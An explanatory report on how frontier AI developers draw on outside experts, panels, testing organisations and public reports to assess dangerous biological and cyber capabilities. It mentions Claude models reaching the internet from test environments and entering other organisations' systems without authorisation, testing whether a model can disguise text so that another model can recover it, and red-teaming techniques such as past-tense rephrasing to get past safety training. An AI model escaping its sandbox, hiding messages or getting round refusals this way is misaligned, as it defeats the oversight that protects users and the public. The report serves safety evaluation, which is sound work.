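# How frontier AI developers gather outside knowledge of dangerous capabilities

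## What do developers need to learn from outsiders, and how do they ask?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train AI models that are at or near the most capable of their day. Before they release a model, and for as long as people use it, they try to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause or enable severe harm, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Much of the knowledge they need for this lies outside the companies, with virologists, security specialists, government laboratories and ordinary users. To get it, developers consult experts, invite specialists to try unreleased models, give early versions to testing organisations, and take reports from researchers and the public.

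*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual candidates for dangerous capabilities: skill in cyberattacks, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research itself, and the ability to act without human control. These subjects are too broad to determine which abilities to track, since some of the knowledge they cover is already in textbooks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's narrower criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be "net new", meaning the same actor could not have caused it on the same scale, or for the same cost, with the tools available before frontier AI.

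That last condition rests on the idea of uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have. If 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 16 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is six percentage points. Uplift depends heavily on who the user is. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into a working operation. Insiders can get round the checks that stop other people. States may gain little in relative terms because they are already capable, but a modest gain could matter more in their hands. A developer therefore needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where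 the AI model would help them.

### Misuse and emergent risk

In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. The developer can work through the attacker's steps, find those where the model would help, and add safeguards there. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on its inputs and outputs.

Developers have no such starting point for emergent risk, because it involves model abilities or behaviour that nobody planned for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent capabilities as hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when outside testers tried GPT-4o's speech functions, the model sometimes answered in an imitation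 of the user's voice. In a more serious case in 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Misuse and emergent risk overlap, since an unplanned ability can be misused once somebody notices it, but developers need to ask about them differently. A developer can ask an expert whether a particular answer would have helped a particular attacker. To find emergent risks, it can only ask people to explore the model and report whatever surprises them. The Singapore Consensus notes that such surprises often come to light only after release.

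### What the developer does not know

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire over years at the bench and seldom write down. For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", in which a novice becomes able to carry out a complex technical task competently. Developers can check a model's answer against a textbook, but to judge whether it would rescue a failed experiment, they need someone who has seen that experiment fail.

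OpenAI built a troubleshooting test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with two models that anyone can download, describes the test's questions as ones that only people who have tried the protocol could answer. Even specialists have only part of this knowledge. An expert with a doctorate, at the 80th percentile of the group, scored 63%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%, so hiring a few biologists would probably not give a developer all the knowledge it needs. Some useful knowledge is also unpublished. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics to test whether GPT-6.2 could predict the outcome of experiments.

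Knowledge of how real attackers work also comes from experience. People who have investigated break-ins, or followed armed groups for years, have a sense of which step usually stops attackers and what they try next. Without that knowledge, a developer may guard a step that attackers could already manage.

Governments classify much of what they know about the design of nuclear weapons and the plans of hostile groups, so company staff without a security clearance cannot write a test on such material or recognise a correct answer to it. The obvious way for developers to draw on this knowledge is to work with government testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute among the company's collaborators, but does not describe any use of classified knowledge.

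Developers also need outsiders to find weaknesses in their own products. OpenAI says it invites outsiders partly to guard against blind spots and "self-confirmation". These are risks because people who build a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that just rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Someone with no knowledge of biology could find that trick if they didn't share the builders' assumptions about what a harmful request looks like.

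### The six channels

Developers gather this knowledge through six main channels, which differ in who takes part and how much of the model they see.

| Channel | Who takes part | At what stage | What they can see | What they hand back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consultation | Scientists, security specialists and others who know a field or a type of attacker | Mostly before testing starts, while the developer decides what to test | Often no model at all: questions, draft threat models, test plans | Advice, threat models, test questions |
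| Specialist panels | Individual experts in fields such as biology, law or medicine | Before release, on one or more versions | The model through a chat window or a programming interface, sometimes without refusals | Survey scores, records of conversations, risk ratings with reasons |
| Testing organisations | Non-profit groups, companies and government institutes | Usually the last weeks before release, sometimes later | Near-final versions with and without safeguards; at times the model's written reasoning or the developer's own results | Measurements by their own methods, written reports, reviews of the developer's methods |
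| Trusted testers | Vetted people and organisations | Shortly before release, or afterwards in place of general access | The model, or a less restricted version of it | Accounts of what the model did in their own work |
| Academic access | University groups and independent researchers | Mostly after release, sometimes earlier by agreement | Usually the public version, sometimes more | Papers, new methods of attack, private reports |
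| Public reporting | Any user, including people who hunt for flaws in return for a reward | After release | The product as everyone else sees it | Reports of flaws and of harm |

The boundaries between channels are loose, and one person may serve in several. The terms are also used loosely. Red teaming means structured attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can find and fix the faults. In expert probing, as OpenAI uses the term, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it helps. In 2024 OpenAI still called both red teaming, and Ahmad and colleagues use that term for the work of scientists who assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models developed biological protocols. The distinction matters because a model can give an expert a great deal of help while its safeguards remain unbroken.

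Expert probing often requires a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that experts can measure what the model can do without refusals interfering. An early snapshot, taken before the developer added safeguards, is a poor substitute. Ahmad and colleagues point out that models at that stage are harder to use and less helpful, and generally do not show everything the finished model will be able to do.

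Outsiders need knowledge from the developer in return. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three depths of access to the model itself:

- Black-box access allows an outsider to send inputs and read outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for instance the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word.
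- White-box access opens the internals fully and includes the ability to retrain the model.

Charnock and colleagues treat information and time separately from access to the model. An evaluator with deep access may know nothing about the training data or the developer's own test results. The time available before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days.

### One model from training to release

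A developer might start training a model in January and plan to release it in November. It would consult experts first, because it has to choose its tests before it has much to test. Biologists and security specialists would help it write threat models. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" By summer, a few outsiders may try the first snapshots of the model to catch new abilities early, although further training can make their findings obsolete.

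In September the developer finishes the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and a panel of specialists tests a helpful-only version. OpenAI arranged this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Biology experts worked from beginning to end through scenarios they had devised, and scored how much the model would help someone with their expertise and how much it would help a novice. Other specialists red-team a version with safeguards in place.

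Testing organisations receive the model when it is nearly final. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity non-profit got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested variants including one with no biological safeguards and others with the full set. Government testers may ask for similar arrangements. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers hacking trials that the institute ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled.

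Around the same time, the developer gives the imaginary model to trusted testers, perhaps a few security firms that will use it to look for flaws in their own networks. If the developer judges some abilities too risky to release to everyone, these testers may keep a less restricted version after the public launch. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model that the company tested in medicinal chemistry and genomics.

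On release day the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, the company's internal use of the models, biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, AI self-improvement, and threat modelling. Academics and the public can now use the model, most of them for the first time. Some report flaws, and a developer may encourage such reports by offering rewards or a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. The developer can also learn from data on how people use the model and from records of harm, two of the sources described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders' findings can then shape the tests for the next model. OpenAI, for example, turns some red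 teamers' findings into automated tests, which it can run again as its models change.

### From GPT-2 to the commitments of 2026

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages over nine months, smallest versions first, while partner institutions studied the model. Preliminary risk assessments accompanied its successor GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. Ahmad and colleagues date the company's regular use of external red teams from the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI recruited outside specialists and began to support independent evaluations before release. Governments also took up the practice. A US executive order of 2023 defined AI red teaming, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, a set of company pledges, included external evaluation. As the arrangements became more formal, OpenAI published excerpts in November 2025 from the contracts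 that its outside assessors sign. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord under which each should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls work. They have since agreed to hire one by 31 December, but the pledges remain voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

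### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts prepared, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance by other means. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them by demanding information or access to a model, or by ordering a recall.

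Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to every provider of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough for the Act to class them as carrying "systemic risk". It calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

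## How do experts help decide which dangers to test for?

Developers cannot test a model for every possible harm, so they have to pick a few dangers and describe each one precisely enough to test. Outside experts help with this before the model is ready. In outline, the developer chooses a broad harm, such as a biological attack, and breaks it into the stages an attacker would have to complete. Specialists judge which stage stops most attempts and what kind of help from a model would get an attacker past it. The developer then writes a test for that kind of help or sets a threshold, which is a level of ability at which it must add safeguards.

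### Finding the stage that stops attackers

Developers have tended to choose which harms to test for by how bad the result could be. In a post on AI and biological risk, Anthropic says it focused its early testing on biological weapons because of the potential consequences, and notes that every safety framework from a frontier developer mentions the subject. The company concedes that biological weapons are not an obvious priority for general-purpose language models, since a developer could have put many other security threats first.

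Cybersecurity researchers can choose more systematically because they have many past attacks to study. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks by attacker, target and method. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they favoured combinations that had been common in the past, were realistic, and would probably become easier with AI. They chose nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs, who trick people into handing over passwords or money, to espionage by states.

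The next step is to divide the harm into stages. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) splits a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing an agent. It then judges whether ESM3, an AI model for biology, would make each step easier, and acknowledges that these judgements are subjective. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues took their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 broad tactics. They kept only the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack.

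An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the chances of completing them, for someone who reaches each one, are 90%, 80%, 10% and 50% in order. The overall chance is 3.6%. A model that made success at the first stage certain would raise this only to 4%, while one that raised the chance at the third stage from 10% to 20% would double it to 7.2%. Specialists who have seen attempts fail can tell the developer to focus on the third stage.

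Help at the easier stages can still raise the overall chance of success. If the model made success at the first two stages certain and didn't change the third, the overall chance would rise to 5%. The ESM3 paper cites a similar mathematical argument by Sandberg and Nelson that, under certain assumptions about how attackers and attacks vary, making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. A developer that tested only for help at the hardest stage could therefore miss a real increase in risk.

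### From threat models to thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) is an early public account of a developer working with outside specialists to decide which dangers to test for. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. They started with threat models, working out what kind of information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be to matter. An attacker often has to combine many correct pieces of information, so counting single alarming answers would be a poor way to measure the danger.

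The experts also used the model directly, through a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products. They had to learn how to question the model and get around its refusals. Anthropic developed quantitative tests as part of the project. Its larger aim was to turn expert knowledge into automated tests that it could rerun on later models without bringing the experts back each time.

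The project found that the model sometimes gave expert-level answers, though not often in most areas. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could pose serious biological risks within two or three years. Other researchers could not check this conclusion because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. Anthropic also did not report how many experts took part or how much they agreed.

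By September 2026, Anthropic had built the idea of a bottleneck into its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two threat models. An AI model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon. A well-resourced team would then no longer need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

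Outside specialists helped build the tests for both thresholds. For CB-1, Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. For CB-2, it worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two tests of biological prediction and design, one of which compares the model with 57 human participants. Anthropic also has panels of experts rate how much help the model gives. For Mythos 5.1, the panels generally used an earlier, helpful-only version.

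Even so, the company writes that it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model has reached CB-1. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, and judges that the model falls short of CB-2.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish when given only a broad goal. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, cannot settle how many systems count as "many" or how strong a defence must be, and OpenAI combined them with expert assessments.

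These thresholds work only if the experts have correctly identified what holds attackers back. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments, which draw on expert input, rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about the routes to a biological weapon. If those assumptions are wrong, a developer may be measuring an ability that attackers already have.

### Interviews, panels and the Delphi method

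In an interview, an expert can explain their reasoning at length and the interviewer can follow up on unexpected remarks, but no other specialist is there to challenge mistakes. On a panel, experts can correct one another, though some may defer to a well-known colleague, and the group may settle on an answer too early.

The Delphi method is meant to let experts exchange views without the social pressure. Each expert answers separately and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise what they said. They repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. The process can clear up disagreements caused by a misread question while keeping real ones visible. However, a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and by then a developer may have a new model to assess.

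The choice of experts matters most where there is little evidence to correct them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and catalogues of software flaws. Biologists have no comparable record of attacks, so they must reason about events that have not happened. The paper therefore recommends that a biology panel include people who know how a test score translates into real-world help, people who know biological weapons well enough to judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence. Governments classify some of the most relevant knowledge, which limits what a panel can discuss.

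In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed the three rounds held between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

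The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that organisations and governments take no further measures against them.

| Risk | Average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
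| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals show uncertainty about the panel's average, so they understate how much individual experts differed. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities. The experts also had different priorities. When each chose the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% included the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

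The averages may be too high because some participants put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues note that such people may be more worried than other experts. The participants were also specialists in AI risk with no proven record of accurate forecasting. The categories are too broad to turn directly into tests. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state building autonomous weapons and a lone person misusing a commercial chatbot. A study like this can help a developer choose which harm to test for, but the developer needs much narrower questions to find the stage where a model would help.

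Murray and colleagues asked questions of that kind about one of their nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock the victim's data and demand payment. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The researchers used a modified Delphi procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also describes. The experts first made estimates alone, then discussed them openly in an online workshop and made new estimates alone.

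The scenario had ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the damage done and the chance of completing a given stage. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. They did this for five tasks of different difficulty, which made about 50 estimates per round. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

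The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. For quantities, the spread also widened as the imagined AI became more capable. The difference may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was only about a third of the figure without it, which suggests that the expert had overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published mainly so that experts could see where they disagree.

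They also tried a cheaper substitute, a language model playing five imaginary specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. The model was therefore least reliable as a substitute on the questions where the human experts disagreed most with each other.

### Threats that nobody has described

All these methods work best for threats that someone can already describe. A developer facing an unknown threat does not know which field it belongs to, and so cannot tell which specialists to invite or what to ask them.

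Sensible rules for choosing scenarios can make this problem worse. Murray and colleagues kept their work manageable by favouring common and realistic attacks, but this would tend to exclude a danger with no precedent. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list even foreseeable misuse scenarios.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers both kinds of threat. Under Measure 3.1, companies that sign the chapter must gather "model-independent information" about each serious risk, meaning information that does not come from testing the model itself. The measure lists eight example methods, including literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and panels, and surveys of lay people. Because these are only examples, a company could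 comply without consulting an outside expert. The information it gathers must inform its list of possible risks, the design of its tests and its model of how harm could occur.

Measure 3.2 requires companies to include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks. This testing is meant to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's abilities and unplanned properties. The measure itself does not require outsiders to do it.

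In 2025, most developers' safety frameworks concentrated on predefined subjects, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not set out a process for detecting new kinds of threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria for risk identification included commitments to classify known risks, to search for unknown ones through open-ended red teaming, and to model how risks could lead to harm. Most developers scored close to zero on the search for unknown risks.

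The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%. A developer that matched the best commitment made by any company on each criterion would have scored 47%, so most developers could have improved by copying their competitors. Across all 65 criteria, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. These figures measure written commitments, and a developer may do more or less open-ended testing than its framework promises.

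### Advice shared across the industry

Developers can also pool what they learn from experts. For its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew on specialists from its member companies and from the wider AI safety and biosecurity fields. The brief covers the fairly new combination of AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks, with specialised biology software. The experts identified two categories of risk. Agents could let people use advanced biological tools they aren't trained to operate, and they could help skilled people develop more dangerous threats than they could before.

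Developers therefore need to test agents and biological tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither has alone. Experts consulted in this way can identify some dangers before anyone has seen them in use, by reasoning about how two familiar technologies might interact. However, the brief describes its conclusions as preliminary, and turning its risk categories into a test with a pass mark would still take much more work.

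Specialist groups also help decide what a model learns. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics, along with datasets, for filtering training text. Developers have used this work in several frontier models. Filtering removes documents on the listed topics before training starts, so the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal, even to someone who gets round its refusals.

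Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio's AI work, write that filtering reduces a model's capacity for catastrophic misuse while preserving its useful abilities, but they give no figures. The Frontier Model Forum warns that further training can partly restore what developers have filtered out of biological tools and datasets. Lists of dangerous topics are also hard to check because they are information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spreads. Their owners have good reason to keep them private, which leaves other experts little chance to notice what is missing.

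SecureBio also writes tests, some of which it licenses to several developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its work in their model reports or risk frameworks. Sharing lets a few specialists serve the whole industry, but a danger they overlook could be missing from several companies' filters and tests at once.

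## How do specialist panels judge what a model can do?

Once a developer has chosen which dangers to test for, it needs people who can recognise them in a model's answers. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power.

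In 2023 OpenAI created a standing group, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, so that it would not have to search for testers before every major release. Its call for applicants asked for proven expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and "no conflicts of interest". OpenAI also wanted members from a range of countries and backgrounds, and members who spoke more than one language. Experience with AI was optional. The fields listed included chemistry, cybersecurity, anthropology, law and child safety. A member might work as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. OpenAI decided whom to invite to each project, and the projects were paid and confidential.

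The call did not define a conflict of interest. A strict rule against such conflicts would probably exclude many of the most knowledgeable people. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers often have research interests or other stakes in the subject. Seeing a model early can give them an unfair advantage in research or business.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and a later copy of OpenAI's call still lists them as closed, but the company kept using the network. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes work by 16 members with doctorates relevant to biosafety. By then the network was one of several sources of testers. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts worked for over 5,000 hours in total. That averages about 12 hours each, spread over many separate exercises. In 2026 Anthropic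 and Amazon also published results from specialist panels or contractors.

### Designing the exercise

The developer's staff usually choose the areas to test and write some opening questions, because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities they expect to improve. In the natural sciences, for example, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking where the model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise a task requires. The specialists can then narrow these questions or add others.

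Who should be on the panel depends on the areas being tested. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI put more weight on expertise in visual misinformation and bias than on the scientific expertise it had wanted for GPT-4.

The developer must also decide which version of the model the panel will use. Ahmad and colleagues compare four possibilities.

| Version | What the panel can learn | Main drawback |
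|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | Which new abilities are starting to appear | Later training may make the findings obsolete |
| Unreleased version with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and what later training has added | It is not as safe as the product that the public will use |
| Unreleased version with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether refusals and filters work together | It may lack the monitoring and account bans of the live product |
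| Released product | How the whole system behaves for ordinary users | People are already using it when the panel finds a fault |

Panel members then receive instructions, which may describe the model's known abilities and limits, the safeguards, the priority areas and how to record results. If the aim is to discover new risks, OpenAI often lets testers explore freely. In more structured exercises, it gives them threat models and a set format for their findings. Structured results are easier to compare, but testers have less reason to look beyond the hazards the developer already had in mind.

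The interface also affects what people find. A chat window like the public one shows them what users will see, while a programming interface lets them send many requests automatically. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several answers side by side, with set questions about them.

OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to test whether GPT-5's reasoning model could help people plan violent attacks. For each request, they compared the model's answer with one from an older model, o3, without knowing which was which. They rated the new model's answer as safer 65% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. OpenAI attributes the result to differences in how much detail the models gave, and to training that taught the new model to give safe partial answers. This kind of comparison can show that a model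 is safer than its predecessor, but not that either is safe enough to release.

Testers usually record the request and the answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of hazard and a risk level. They may also explain how they chose the risk level, which especially helps company staff who lack the specialist training to see why an ordinary-looking answer is dangerous.

### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

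After the exercise, the developer's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave.

Developers can build an automated test from the testers' requests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of self-harm imagery, misleading pictures and jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past safeguards. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests based on the testers' requests. OpenAI then used another GPT-4 system to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused the forbidden ones or rewrote them sufficiently.

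Some findings lead to a new kind of test. Testers found that GPT-4 could convert text to and from formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into a string of letters, digits and symbols. OpenAI then tested whether GPT-4 could disguise or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

The 16 network members who tested ChatGPT Agent were asked to get dangerous biological information past its safeguards. They made 179 submissions, 25 of which reported that the model was too cautious. In 16 cases the content exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policies allowed the answer. The testers also provided material for a test that OpenAI has used on several models.

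OpenAI also collected difficult requests from experienced testers with biosafety-relevant doctorates and tested different models on them, with no safeguards beyond the models' own training. The older o4-mini answered 77.9% of the requests safely, ChatGPT Agent 87.9% and GPT-5's reasoning model 92.1%. However, the test covers only tactics the testers already thought of, and a developer may train later models to resist those tactics without making them safer against new ones.

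### The limits that OpenAI acknowledges

Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming alone is not enough to assess a model's risks. A panel tests a model at one point in time, and its findings may no longer apply after an update. The work is also too expensive for some smaller organisations.

Testers can suffer psychological harm from thinking like attackers and reading harmful material, and Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. The findings can also be dangerous if they leak, since a new jailbreak would help attackers.

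Panels are also limited by what their members know. This matters more as models improve, because people need more knowledge to judge whether an advanced answer is dangerous. SecureBio has since reported that an unreleased model outscored every human specialist on its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. A specialist may still recognise practical problems that such a test leaves out, but can no longer assume that an unfamiliar answer is wrong.

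### Expert probing, step by step

To judge how much a model could help if its safeguards failed, OpenAI uses expert probing, which produces structured survey answers.

To test ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited seven experts with professional or academic backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity. It gave them a helpful-only version of the model, and each spent three to five hours on potentially dangerous biological tasks. Some tasks required the model to take actions, such as using biological design software or downloading genomes, while others only required it to give answers, for example by finding a laboratory protocol or working out why an experiment had failed.

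The experts then filled out a survey. They scored how well the model had completed their tasks and gave a general assessment. They also judged how much the model would help people with different levels of skill, and compared it with other models and resources they knew. Their judgement about novices was a prediction, since no novices took part in the sessions.

On average, the experts rated the model's success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. The model performed at about a specialist's level on tasks that required only answers, but it did worse when it had to act, partly because of technical faults and incomplete responses.

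The experts thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain most, because they already had laboratory experience and could judge what the model told them. The model might reduce days of research to minutes. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. A developer that looked only at the average score of 7.7 would miss these differences between users.

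The sessions were also short. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that an attacker would need to use the model for weeks or months, but the seven experts spent a combined 21 to 35 hours with it, so they had to estimate how the model's help and errors would add up over a much longer project.

A separate panel from Signature Science, which specialises in life sciences for national security, examined whether ChatGPT Agent could help design new biological threats. Its biosecurity and chemistry experts wrote their own scenarios, tried them on a version of the model without safeguards and compared the results with OpenAI's risk thresholds. They rated none of the conversations as "Critical". The model could summarise published research on creating and modifying threats, but the experts found no significant help with designing new ones that were both feasible and dangerous.

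OpenAI combined these ratings with its other tests. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Boaz Barak of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that, based on the company's evaluations and outside experts, the model without safeguards could offer advice "closer to a subject matter expert".

OpenAI says GPT-5's system card also covers the expert probing of the model. But the card's list of biological capability tests does not include this probing, so the panel's size and scores are unclear.

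The GPT-5 card describes a panel of 19 people with doctorates in biological fields who red-teamed the safeguards. Over ten days and about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three of the reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a biological weapon, and the company says its monitoring system would have blocked all three. These figures cannot be compared with the 7.7 for ChatGPT Agent, which measured what the model could do when it did not refuse.

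### Anthropic's panels in 2026

Anthropic published results from expert red teaming and two trials of uplift in biology in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Despite its name, the red teaming was close to what OpenAI calls expert probing, because the experts rated how much the model could help. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online digest of the card.

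The digest also reports that the model gave specific, usable information that saved experts time. But the model lacked original scientific reasoning, overcomplicated plans and was poor at judging which ones would work. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known weapons, but not CB-2, which covers new ones.

It is harder for a panel to judge whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist than whether a novice could follow instructions, because few people know what such a specialist would contribute. The digest's *Section 2* mentions only two chemical experts, both with experience in defence against chemical weapons. Much like the biologists, they found that the model was a useful aid to skilled people but did not offer new insights.

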